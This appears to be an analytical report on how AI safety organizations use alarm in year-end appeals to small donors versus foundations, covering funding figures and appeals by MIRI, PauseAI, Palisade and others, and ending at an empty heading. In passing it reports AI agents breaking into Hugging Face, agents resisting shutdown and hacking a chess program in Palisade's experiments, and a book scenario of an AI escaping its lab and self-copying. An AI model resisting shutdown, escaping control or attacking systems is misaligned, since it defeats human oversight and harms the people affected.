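# Alarm in Fundraising Appeals by AI Safety Organizations: Individual Donors and Foundations Compared

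## Who pays for AI safety work and how they are asked

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, research groups and campaigns that try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing disasters. Some test whether AI models deceive people or can get around human control. Others draft laws, train new researchers or try to persuade the public. When a swarm of AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked two outside groups to analyze the breach. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by philanthropic grants, as Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

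The fear that AI could kill everyone starts with how it is made. Developers train a model instead of programming it line by line, so they cannot be sure what goals it ends up with. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* describes the risk calmly: AI systems might pursue goals that nobody gave them and harm people in the process. Pessimists argue that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would have reason to stop people from switching it off or competing with it for resources, and that people would lose that contest. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, a grantmaker calls catastrophe near-certain if such a system arrives while the theory of controlling it is anywhere near its present state. Many people in the field put the odds much lower and still think the work is worth funding.

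### Where the money comes from

Individual donors give their own money in response to a public appeal. Most are small donors, whose single gift does not change an organization's budget. Major donors give sums as large as foundation grants, usually after private contact. Institutional funders are foundations or grantmaking funds whose staff or appointed reviewers assess applications. Funders' minimums roughly indicate what counts as a major donor. Coefficient Giving looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and the advisory group Longview Philanthropy opens its private funds to people giving over $100,000, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is a platform where projects post public funding proposals, and keeps the most complete public tally of who funds what.

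Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Other donors supplied more than $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. The organization committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

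The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes rounds in which appointed evaluators recommend grants to a very rich funder. In 2025 the funder was Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. The evaluators recommended $34.33 million in grants, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI share at about $29 million. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026, and the main round grew to $63.13 million, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz.

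The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns for limits on AI development and also makes grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, an entry on the critical watchdog site InfluenceWatch. Part of the gift serves as an endowment. FLI's *Finances* page reports spending of $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants. Manifund counts only the eight grants on FLI's published list, which total $7.08 million, and leaves FLI out of its main table.

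That table covers thirteen funders. These are the six largest by expected giving in 2026, with the other seven added together:

| Funder | Whose money | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors it advises | $60M | $200M |
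| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, not seeking donations | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors, pooled | no figure | $100M |
| SFF | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | $64M |
| Seven others | Various | about $32M | about $138M |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million and $1.85 billion. These totals are imprecise because they count some money twice, where one funder gives to another, and because the OpenAI Foundation has not published the grants behind its estimate. Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare and other causes. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the foundation's own because it includes a second fund, for global catastrophic risks in general. Manifund also runs a grant database, Trace, which listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding when *Announcing Trace* appeared in August 2026 and $3.5 billion by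 November. For funders that report nothing, Manifund enters its best guesses and marks them as estimates.

The table has no row for small donors, and nobody publishes a total for them. The only figures available are a few from individual organizations. An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page listed $85,000 in income from individual and new donors in 2024, compared with $17 million in spending. FLI, which has an endowment, did only "limited fundraising" that year, so the figure is poor evidence of what the public would give if asked more actively.

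The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a better case because it has asked the public for money for many years. It is a Californian nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone. MIRI's *Top Contributors* page lists a total of 4,872 contributors over its history and names those who have given $5,000 or more and want recognition. Five supporters account for about $27.4 million of the $34.6 million from recent supporters listed on that page: Open Philanthropy, Buterin, SFF, Tallinn and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research groups. These sums include earlier gifts and the matching money that gifts released. If each of the roughly 4,700 unnamed contributors had given $1,000, their total would be less than Buterin's.

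Small donors therefore provide little of the money despite their numbers, even at an organization that courts them. The big funders also overlap. Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving and paid for nearly half of SFF's 2026 main round. If both turn down the same alarmed applicant, that may be closer to one decision than to two.

### What the share listings of 2026 may change

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money from the sale. The company put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. About half of its staff take part in a share-donation program. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each pledged by a newer employee.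 TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their stakes, $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing.

According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Donors can then leave shares in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no yearly payout requirement.

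Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, American philanthropy could gain around $40 billion a year, assuming the new donors spend a tenth of their assets annually. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, and nonprofits in global health and animal welfare are already seeking it. Still, one percent would be $400 million, about what Manifund counts for Coefficient Giving in 2025. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of projects that need funding, predicts that the established funders will absorb much of the new capital. The field would then depend on institutions as much as before, though more donors would fund those institutions. FLI takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company. For organizations that do, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out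 an awkward consequence, which is that independent scrutiny of the AI companies would rise and fall with the companies' share prices.

The new donors also don't fit the usual donor categories. An Anthropic engineer with $5 million to give is a private individual who can give as much as a major donor, and is unlikely to need a fundraising letter to learn that AI might be dangerous.

### How a year-end appeal works

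An organization that wants money from an institution fills in a form, sends a budget and answers questions, often for several funders at once. Sometimes the funder approaches the organization first. Coefficient Giving, for example, finds most of its grants through its own research.

The public is asked through a year-end appeal. Many charities send their main request in November or December, when people think about giving and American taxpayers have a last chance to deduct gifts from that year's income. The appeal usually names a target, such as $2 million, and a deadline, commonly December 31. It also tends to state how many months of spending the organization's reserves would cover. Four months of reserves makes the need clear but may worry donors about whether the organization will survive, while three years of reserves reassures them but gives them a reason to donate elsewhere.

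Many appeals include a matching grant, which a funder pays out only to the extent that other people give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced a formal version in 2025. Its funder pledges to match each dollar of outside donations at a set rate, up to a ceiling. To collect a full pledge of $600,000, an organization must raise $1.2 million elsewhere if the rate is 0.5, $600,000 if it is 1, and $200,000 if it is 3. Applicants who agreed to receive some of their funding this way got a boost in the evaluation. SFF says it wants to bring in a wider range of donors and make organizations more independent.

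About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025 took this form. MIRI's share was unusually high, at $1.39 million of $1.61 million. The amount an institution gives can therefore depend on how well an organization appeals to the public, which links two audiences that the rest of the argument treats as separate. Matching also makes donation records harder to interpret, because a rise in gifts in December may be due to the warning in the letter, the match, the tax year or all three.

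### What counts as alarm

Alarm here means any of three things, which can appear separately in an appeal. Each invented sentence below contains only one of them.

- A high stated probability of disaster: "We put the chance that AI kills everyone at 60 percent."
- Frightening language: "If this goes wrong, everyone you love will die and nobody will be left to bury them."
- Urgency, a claim that time is short: "The decisions that matter most will come in the next eighteen months."

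The sentence with the number is as dry as a weather forecast. The one about burial has neither a number nor a date.

Funders' own writing combines these elements in unexpected ways. Coefficient Giving, the biggest institution in the field, expresses urgency in the style of a staff memo when it explains its faster grantmaking by saying that "transformative AI may arrive soon, and the world isn't ready for it." Recalling why the foundation took up AI safety about ten years ago, Berger told Smith, "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome." That case for giving did not depend on a high probability. A claim that institutions dislike alarm therefore needs to specify which element they dislike.

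In this report, "alarm" covers urgent claims about AI, such as "AI may escape control within three years," but not fundraising deadlines, such as "our match expires on December 31." Both give readers a reason to act now, but the deadline is a fact about the fundraiser rather than a claim about the world.

### The claim under test

A common view is that fear persuades the public to donate to AI safety organizations but puts off professional grantmakers, and that the organizations know this. Each of these three claims could be true or false regardless of the other two.

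1. Alarm raises giving by individuals. The best evidence would be an experiment in which a charity sends two versions of the same appeal to people chosen at random, one more alarming than the other, and compares both the response rate (the share of recipients who give) and the average gift. An experiment on AI safety donors would count for most. One on hunger or climate appeals counts for less, since those donors rarely need convincing that the problem exists. Donation records are weaker evidence because of selection effects, differences that come from who ends up in a group and not from how anyone treated them. People who give to a very alarmed organization may have been alarmed before they ever read its letter.

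2. Alarm does not raise giving by institutions, or it lowers it. These are two different claims, and the weaker one is easier to satisfy. A foundation whose staff already expect transformative AI within a few years may simply learn nothing from an applicant's warning. Evidence that alarm lowers giving would have to be stronger, such as rejections that cite an applicant's tone, published criteria that penalize it, or calm and alarmed applicants with similar work and different results. Large grants to openly alarmed organizations would count against it. Since a few people supply most of the money, the number of independent decisions to learn from is small.

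3. Organizations adjust what they say accordingly. The natural test is to set one organization's public appeal beside its grant application from the same year. Internal messages or former employees' accounts would say more about motive, which matters because a grant form asks for a budget and a letter to the public does not, so the two would differ even if nobody were tailoring anything. If an organization gave the same warning for years before it needed the public's money, that would count against the proposition. Organizations could also adjust their message on a mistaken belief about what pays, in which case this proposition would be true while the other two were false.

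## What the appeals to individual donors say

If AI safety organizations think that alarm brings in money from the public, it should appear in their fundraising letters to the public. MIRI's letters are a good place to start because it has been asking for donations long enough that we can compare an early letter with a recent one.

### MIRI's appeal of December 2025

The appeal that MIRI (2025) published on December 1 opens with a target of $6 million, a grant from SFF that would match the first $1.6 million dollar for dollar, and a deadline of midnight on December 31. MIRI then describes itself as a nonprofit that helps humanity make "smart and sober decisions" about smarter-than-human AI. It says it worked on technical research until about 2022 and has since turned to "raising an alarm." A link to donate follows. Before that link, the appeal refers to human extinction only in the title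 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares.

Next, the appeal quotes a passage from the book, which warns that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." The text continues, "We are not exaggerating for effect." It then says that the default outcome is lethal but "the situation is not hopeless," because nobody has built such a system yet and people can still prevent it.

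MIRI claims that death is practically certain if somebody builds a superintelligence, but gives no figure for the chance that somebody will. A reader who expects governments to agree on a ban could therefore accept the whole claim and still expect to live. MIRI presumably denies exaggerating because people discount what charities tell them, especially claims like this one. In the hopeful line, MIRI describes what humanity can do but not what a donor's $100 can do.

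Most of the rest is a progress report. MIRI describes the book's reception and adds that several members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking, though how much of that will turn into action "remains to be seen." The only strong language in these pages is a reference to "this suicide race." The communications team has about seven full-time staff and wants to hire someone to follow AI news, someone to maintain relationships with allies, and someone to measure which messages and arguments work. Since that last role is still unfilled, MIRI probably has not chosen its own wording by systematic testing.

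The appeal has a section of similar length on the governance team's work. The team has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and it wants to work out which laws would let governments verify how companies use AI chips. MIRI's chief executive testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons four days before the appeal went out.

MIRI then explains how it set its target. It expected to have spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and to end the year with $10 million in reserve. Its middle estimate for 2026 spending was $8 million, and it likes to hold two years of spending in reserve, so it needed another $6 million to reach $16 million. In footnotes, MIRI divides the 2026 budget into $2.6 million for operations, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, and warns that the book will not bring in any net income. These figures show that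 MIRI could have run for more than a year without new gifts, which is a strange thing to disclose if the purpose is to frighten people into giving. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the drive fell well short of its target.

MIRI is surprisingly mild about timing, telling donors only that the next few years "may be an especially important window of opportunity." It closes the appeal by repeating that the default outcome is lethal but the situation is not hopeless, and that "humanity has the ability to hit the brakes."

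By a rough count, about a tenth of the roughly 2,500 words are alarm, including the remark about the window and the "suicide race." About a quarter deal with money, if the footnotes are included. The remaining two-thirds describe work done, work planned and people MIRI would like to hire. These proportions depend on how one classifies each passage, and they understate the effect of the warning, which appears near the start and again at the end, where readers are more likely to notice it.

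### The appeal of summer 2015

Ten years earlier, Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, asked for money in a very different tone. He wrote that if AI came to match or exceed human intelligence, human progress "could be accelerated greatly — or cut short prematurely." He promised faster cures for disease and stronger economies before discussing any danger, and returned to the benefits afterwards.

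In between, he argued for the danger in three steps. First, computers do what programmers write, which may not be what the programmers meant. A capable system built to cure cancer quickly might calculate that the surest way is to kidnap people for experiments, and it might resist shutdown and make backups of itself. Second, systems much more intelligent than people could gain a decisive technological or strategic advantage, which would make the wrong goal catastrophic. The same system might strip the planet of resources to build computers for studying proteins. Third, superintelligence might follow human-level AI too quickly for anyone to add safety at the last minute.

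These details are more frightening than anything in the 2025 appeal, which contains no scene. About a sixth of Soares's roughly 2,100 words concern danger or lack of time, compared with a tenth of the 2025 appeal. Soares was also more explicit about urgency, calling 2015 "a critical moment" and writing that "time is of the essence." By this he meant only that AI safety had suddenly become respectable and he feared the new interest would fade or go entirely to drones and driverless cars.

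The 2015 appeal is calmer in ways that a count of alarming words would miss. Soares hedged ("could," "may well"), gave reasons where MIRI later stated only a conclusion, and offered something to hope for besides survival.

| | Soares, 2015 | MIRI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's purpose | Technical work toward "beneficial" smarter-than-human AI | "Smart and sober decisions" about it |
| Benefits of AI | Cures, growth, faster science | Not mentioned |
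| Case for the danger | Three steps, with a worked example | A quoted conclusion; the reasoning is in the book |
| Remedy | Solve the technical problem in time | Stop the race by international agreement |
| What more money buys | Researchers, and at $6M a second research team | Communications and policy staff, and two years of reserves |

Soares also asked for money differently, setting out five funding levels. At $250,000 MIRI could hire one to three more researchers, at $500,000 it could build a core team of ten, and at $6 million it could start a second team on a different technical approach. He invited readers to "collectively decide" how fast the organization should grow. The drive had no donation match, and Soares explained that the large donors who usually supplied one were giving directly to the drive that year.

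The hopeful wording lasted for years. MIRI (2017) wanted smarter-than-human AI to have "a positive impact on the world," and MIRI (2018) described its mission as maximizing the "potential humanitarian benefit" of the technology. It took part in matching drives in both years, and professional poker players ran the second. MIRI held no public fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, a period in which it moved from research to warning the public. In March 2026 the donation platform Every.org still carried a page on which MIRI offered "foundational mathematical research" and said that the field of AI had a reputation for overselling its progress. People who used that page could give to the most alarmed organization in the field without seeing its warnings.

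### PauseAI's volunteers and PauseAI US's phone calls

PauseAI is a protest movement that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems. Its American counterpart, PauseAI US, is a separate nonprofit run by Holly Elmore. Both groups organize street protests.

The American group, PauseAI US, comes closer to this. In October 2026, its donation page asked for help to pause AI "Before It's Too Late" and to "raise the alarm." But the word "extinction" appeared only once, in a description of volunteers speaking plainly to their representatives about the risk of human extinction. The page told donors that other people would deliver the warning, and it reported 194 meetings with lawmakers, more than 5,000 calls and emails, and over 50 local groups in 25 states.

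PauseAI US makes a political case for giving. It expects to do good even without a treaty, arguing that when activists ask for a complete pause, milder rules look moderate and become easier to pass. It says most of its benefit will "likely" come this way. This is a cleverer argument for its effectiveness than MIRI's, because a donor can doubt that a pause will ever happen and still think the money well spent.

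In a separate drive on the same page, PauseAI US asks for $10,000 to license two years of advocacy software. Supporters who want to phone Congress currently need a volunteer to talk them through several steps, and the group tracks the calls with a Google form. It says that with better software, more people would finish the call and it could count them. The appeal makes only this practical case and does not mention the end of the world.

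The international group went further in this direction with "PauseAI's Little Helpers," its drive of December 2025. PauseAI posted short videos of volunteers called Maxime, Raluca and Mark. The drive showed PauseAI's own activists, in Santa hats, whereas many charities show people who are suffering. PauseAI asked for €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers a stipend of €175 a month, which would cover ten stipends for a year. It explained that the stipend would let someone who can spare a few hours at weekends lead a chapter or work with policymakers. Private donors promised to double each gift. The only reference to danger is a passing mention of "the AI safety crisis" that the volunteers had decided to do something about, and the shorter version on PauseAI's own website omits it.

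PauseAI's year-round donation page uses no catastrophic language. It lists what the money pays for (events, legal fees, online advertising) and what the group has done, such as organizing more than 15 protests in seven countries.

When these groups do write about time running out, they often mean that their own money is running out. PauseAI UK told readers in 2026 that the international organization could fund it until the end of June and that it had no funding after that. It mentioned this so far into its first-year review that a commenter accused it of burying the lede. Elmore also argued from need in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, which asked for votes in an online poll that decided how to divide a pool of donations. She pointed out that her group was small and that many of the usual charitable funders exclude political organizations, so a modest sum would matter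 more to it than to the Animal Welfare Fund, an established fund that seemed to be its main competitor.

### Research groups that ask the same donors

Several organizations with little interest in public protest also compete for December donations. Of these, Forethought, a research group that studies how society could handle the arrival of superintelligence, differs most from MIRI. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought asks for $3.9 million, or $2.4 million for a more basic version, and gives two complete budgets. The smaller, of $4.1 million for 2026, pays for 12.93 full-time posts, and the larger, of $5.1 million, pays for 16.02. Forethought studies alarming subjects, including coups carried out with the help of AI and takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but it lists them as research topics. To reassure donors, it notes that Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving have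 both evaluated it and recommend it to donors they advise.

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies s-risks, in which advanced technology causes suffering on an enormous scale. These may be the worst prospect of all, but the tone of its appeal is calm (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). It asks for $400,000, in part to keep twelve months of reserves, and reports on bargaining methods that might keep AI systems from catastrophic conflict and on experiments about "spitefulness" in trained models. It tells donors that its executive director and then its research director left during the year, and that community work suffered as a result. As evidence of success, it cites other researchers, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic, who have followed up its work on models that turn malicious after narrow training.

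Palisade Research (2025) falls between these groups and MIRI. It tests whether AI systems resist human control, and it writes of "civilization-scale risks" and of losing control to AI "forever." As evidence, it cites its own experiments, in which some AI agents resisted being shut down despite explicit instructions to allow it, and others cheated at chess by hacking the program. The rest of the appeal gives practical details: about seven months of runway (how long its existing money would last), a match of up to $1,133,000 from SFF, and plans to hire two to four research engineers and two or three people to explain the findings to the public.

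The most unusual of these appeals comes from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley. In *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (habryka, 2025), a post of almost 15,000 words, its head asks for about $2 million to get through the year and expects to shut the organization down if it raises less than $1.4 million. This is the firmest threat in any of the appeals here, and it concerns Lightcone's survival, not humanity's. Lightcone's short donation page does say that "we might not even survive the century," right after a sentence about billions of flourishing galaxies. *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* also lists the campus's costs and revenue, including a $1 million annual interest payment on its mortgage, and explains that several institutions still rate Lightcone highly but have stopped or cut their grants for political or institutional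 reasons.

Lightcone Infrastructure also tells donors things that weaken its own appeal. It built the website for AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years, and it presents this as a major success. But it says that the scenario's dates are too early, that the attention was probably good for the world, though this is "certainly not obvious," and that Lightcone deserves about 30% of the credit. An organization that wanted to exploit fear of short timelines would be unlikely to volunteer that the dates are too early. The same post is less modest elsewhere, calling Lightcone "the best bet you have" for turning money into a good future.

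### The components compared

| Appeal | Stated probability | Frightening language | Urgency about AI | Efficacy claim | Match | Budget detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2015 | None | Kidnapping, a stripped planet; explanatory tone | "Time is of the essence" | Research can solve the problem; money goes further now | None | Five targets, with the hires each allows |
| MIRI, 2025 | Certain death if anyone builds superintelligence; no percentage | "Everyone … will die"; "suicide race" | Next few years "may be" a key window | People can still stop; lawmakers are listening | 1:1 up to $1.6M | Spending, reserves, budget by department |
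| PauseAI US, 2026 | None | "Human extinction," once | "Before It's Too Late" | Asking for a pause eases milder rules | None | Price of software; no overall budget |
| PauseAI, "Little Helpers," 2025 | None | "AI safety crisis," once | None | A stipend frees a volunteer's time | 1:1 up to €21,000 | Ten stipends for a year |
| Palisade Research, 2025 | None | "Civilization-scale risks" | None | Members of Congress cite its research | 1:1 up to $1,133,000 | Runway and planned hires |
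| Forethought, 2025 | None | None | None | More researchers, and work with AI companies | None | Two full budgets |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025 | None | "Worst-case risks," in technical prose | None | AI companies follow up its research | None | Target and reserves |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, 2025 | None in its case for funding | Almost none | AI will matter "probably reasonably soon" | "Best bet" for good futures | 12.5% on up to $2.6M | Costs, revenue, mortgage interest |

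None of the organizations in the table uses a percentage estimate of the chance of doom to argue for donations. This is notable because people in AI safety often exchange such estimates, and a high one would be easy to put in a letter. MIRI's conditional certainty is the nearest equivalent. MIRI also uses the most frightening language, while some appeals use none. Claims that time is short are rarer and vaguer than one would expect given the subject.

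All of these organizations describe what they have done and what more money would buy. They usually say that a gift pays for a researcher, a stipend or a piece of software, which then produces papers, chapters or phone calls. They seldom explain how these would reduce the chance of disaster, which is all that efficacy means in this report. The omission is understandable, since nobody knows how to measure that effect, but it leaves donors to work out the most important step themselves.

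Matching offers have little to do with an appeal's tone. SFF offered matches to MIRI, Palisade and Lightcone, which write very differently, and also to AI Safety Camp, a training program whose appeal in early 2026 opened with an endorsement from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. SFF matched each dollar given to MIRI with another dollar, up to a limit, and each dollar given to Lightcone with twelve and a half cents. More alarming appeals don't consistently give more or less budget detail either. MIRI made the most frightening claim but published fuller accounts than the Center on Long-Term Risk did in its quiet overview.

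### The giving season of 2026

Appeals in the new season have so far been more urgent about AI. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), published on November 25, collects descriptions of grassroots groups that need money. Vael Gates, who founded one such group, introduces the list by saying that the window for slowing AI down is "likely short" and that more funding would be useful "in terms of weeks, not months." This is the plainest claim in any of these appeals that time is short, and it uses no frightening imagery. Gates also argues that grassroots groups have received much less money than the rest of the field, that few people realize this, and that groups short of money become too cautious to act when they get the chance.

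Humans in Control (2026), the group that Gates founded, presents a drastic aim in moderate terms. It wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control, which is close to what MIRI wants. Its stated principles are that AI should help people rather than replace them, that companies and governments should answer for harm, and that nobody should build what they cannot control. In Germany, COAI Research's *Help keep humanity in charge of AI development* puts a similar slogan above a list of costs, with €90,000 for each of two doctoral positions and €30,000 for a year's running costs.

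Giving Tuesday, the American day for charitable donations, fell on December 1. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that works on nuclear risk as well as AI, told supporters in *Giving Tuesday 2026* (2026) that "the stakes are hard to overstate" but did not say what they were. Mowshowitz writes mostly about AI, but he opened his post that day, *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), with a letter from Balsa Research, a small group he works with that wants to repeal the Jones Act, an old American law that restricts shipping between domestic ports.

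Balsa's letter is a useful control because it looks like an AI safety appeal in everything but the warning. It lists funding levels of $250,000 and $650,000, a cost for each hire (about $150,000 for an economic analyst), and a limited time to act, because a temporary waiver of the law expires in February 2027. Organizations evidently use this format for a certain kind of donor, whether or not they think lives are at stake.

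MIRI had not announced a new fundraiser by September 2026. On the first anniversary of their book, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2026) gave away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and asked readers to pass them on.

### Who reads these appeals

Most of these texts appeared on LessWrong or on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways to do good. Many readers of both sites accepted long ago that AI could be catastrophic. MIRI posted its 2025 appeal on both sites without a long argument for the extinction claim, perhaps because these readers already knew it.

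The Effective Altruism Forum also shapes what organizations write. The EA Forum's *Giving Season (2025)* (2025) describes its program of themed weeks from November 10 to the end of the year, including one for posts about what a charity would do with additional money. The template in the EA Forum's *Marginal funding* includes the name of the project, how it would probably use extra donations, and anything else that helps readers judge their value, such as how much more the organization could produce with an assistant. It includes no question about how terrible the problem is. An appeal that follows this template will read like a grant application, even if its writer is alarmed.

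Readers apply the same standard in the comments, where they ask whether a donation would be good value. Under MIRI's appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organizations in the field, and hoped for "some concrete answers." An employee replied by defending MIRI's past research and the book.

The appeals are therefore weak evidence of how alarm would work on the general public. People who read a 15,000-word fundraising post with a paragraph about mortgage interest are an unusual audience. MIRI writes differently when it addresses the public. In a review of its November 2026 advertising campaign, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) described a video that tells viewers, without argument, that superintelligence threatens everything they love.

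Some donors are more frightened than the organizations they support. One donor explained on Palisade's donation page, below the sober description of its experiments, that he wanted "to see my niece & nephew grow up." A supporter wrote under an earlier and rather practical appeal by PauseAI US that funding the group was "pretty much the only way we're going to survive" the next five to ten years. Both were evidently alarmed before they read the appeals.

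## Books and public campaigns that warn of extinction

Donors as frightened as these must have been afraid before they reached a donation page. A charity that wants more of them can try to alarm people who have never read a fundraising post. MIRI has made two large attempts at this, a book in September 2025 and an advertising campaign in November 2026, both meant to change minds and politics. They may or may not also bring in money, because a person can believe a warning without donating.

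### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the conclusion that MIRI quoted in its appeal. They say that developers train AI systems without choosing the systems' goals, so a superintelligence would pursue aims that nobody intended, and people would not survive it. The book includes a story in which an AI escapes its lab, runs copies of itself on unmonitored machines and eventually releases a virus.

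Soares is certain about the outcome he warns of but vague about how it would happen. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he compares this to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, where he is sure who will win but less sure which piece will deliver checkmate. The comparison assumes that the AI would be playing against humanity, which requires a separate argument.

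The podcast host Nicholas Thompson asked Soares, MIRI's president, whether he saw a better than even chance that humans will be gone in ten years, and Soares said that was how it looked to him. MIRI's December 2025 appeal included no such figure. Soares was therefore blunter with a general audience than MIRI had been with its donors, which is odd if the purpose of the alarm is to raise money. But several alarming incidents happened between the appeal and the interview, so the difference in audience may not be the only reason he was blunter.

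The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and MIRI counts millions of views for the authors' interviews and appearances. Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon, the economist Ben Bernanke and a retired three-star general endorsed it. Some journalists called it a must-read, while others dismissed it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, recalls that Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy on April 1, 2022. The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but it put MIRI's despair on public record three years before the book. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, whose own work will destroy the world according to their critics, criticized the book in a November 2025 review, but wrote that it comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom.

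The book lost money even though it was a bestseller. MIRI wrote in a footnote to its appeal that the costs of producing and promoting it "have far exceeded any income." The authors had warned before publication that they would probably never "see a dime." MIRI doesn't say how large the loss was, but its total spending in 2025 was within the range of the previous six years, $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year.

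MIRI says the book's core function was to raise an alarm and spur people to act, and by that standard losing money on it would not make it a failure. As a fundraising investment, the book would pay off only if enough readers became donors. The fundraising drive that opened eleven weeks after publication raised just over $1.8 million of its $6 million target. Because MIRI had taken a long break from fundraising, there is no recent drive without a bestseller for comparison.

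In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the appeal, MIRI admitted that its new plans had little precedent and offered the book as some evidence that it could succeed at things it had never tried. A critic in the same discussion quoted Clara Collier's review of the book in *Asterisk* magazine. Donors could therefore treat the book as a track record, much as a grantmaker would, and argue about how good a record it was.

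### From reader to donor

A stranger becomes a regular donor in roughly five steps: noticing the warning, coming to believe it, subscribing to the organization's news, making a first gift, and giving again later. People drop out at every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign reaches a million people, 100,000 of them come to believe the warning, 5,000 of those subscribe, and 100 subscribers give $100 each, for a total of $10,000. Convincing twice as many people would double that sum if the later rates stayed the same. Writing better emails to the 5,000 subscribers might also double it, for much less money.

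MIRI has good figures only for the first step, attention, which sales rank and viewing numbers measure. To gauge belief, it relied on its staff's impression that strangers and friends knew more about the danger than before, and took it more seriously once they heard about it from sources they trusted. Researchers have measured belief more carefully, but mostly with other messages. MIRI also counted new donors in December 2025, but it cannot tell from the count which of them had read the book. Repeat gifts take at least two giving seasons to measure, and for people who discovered MIRI through the book, the second is only now under way.

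Averages can also hide a book's effect on major donors. A few people supply most of the field's money, so a book that moved only one of its 100,000 readers could still bring in many times what it cost, even though a survey of those readers would almost certainly suggest it had failed.

### One year on

In their review of September 16, 2026, Yudkowsky and colleagues mention that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January, but most of their recap of the year is about AI systems. They describe coding agents that could automate hours of work, an Anthropic model that could hack at the level of a nation-state, and agents that began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were attacking other companies by July. They tell readers, "we need all hands on deck."

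These events make it very hard to isolate the book's effect. Soares told Thompson that he found the Hugging Face break-in encouraging because it let the public see some of what he had been arguing and caused no known lasting damage. Gioino says his warnings began to reach a wider audience in September 2026, a year after the book was published. That month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

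Interest seems to have dipped before it rose. A 2026 podcast episode, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, released months after the book, starts from the premise that people had "moved on" from the subject and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. A cyberattack and a resignation may have drawn more attention to the warning than the bestseller did. If donations rise this December, MIRI will have trouble telling how much each contributed.

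### The "Do Not Accept" campaign

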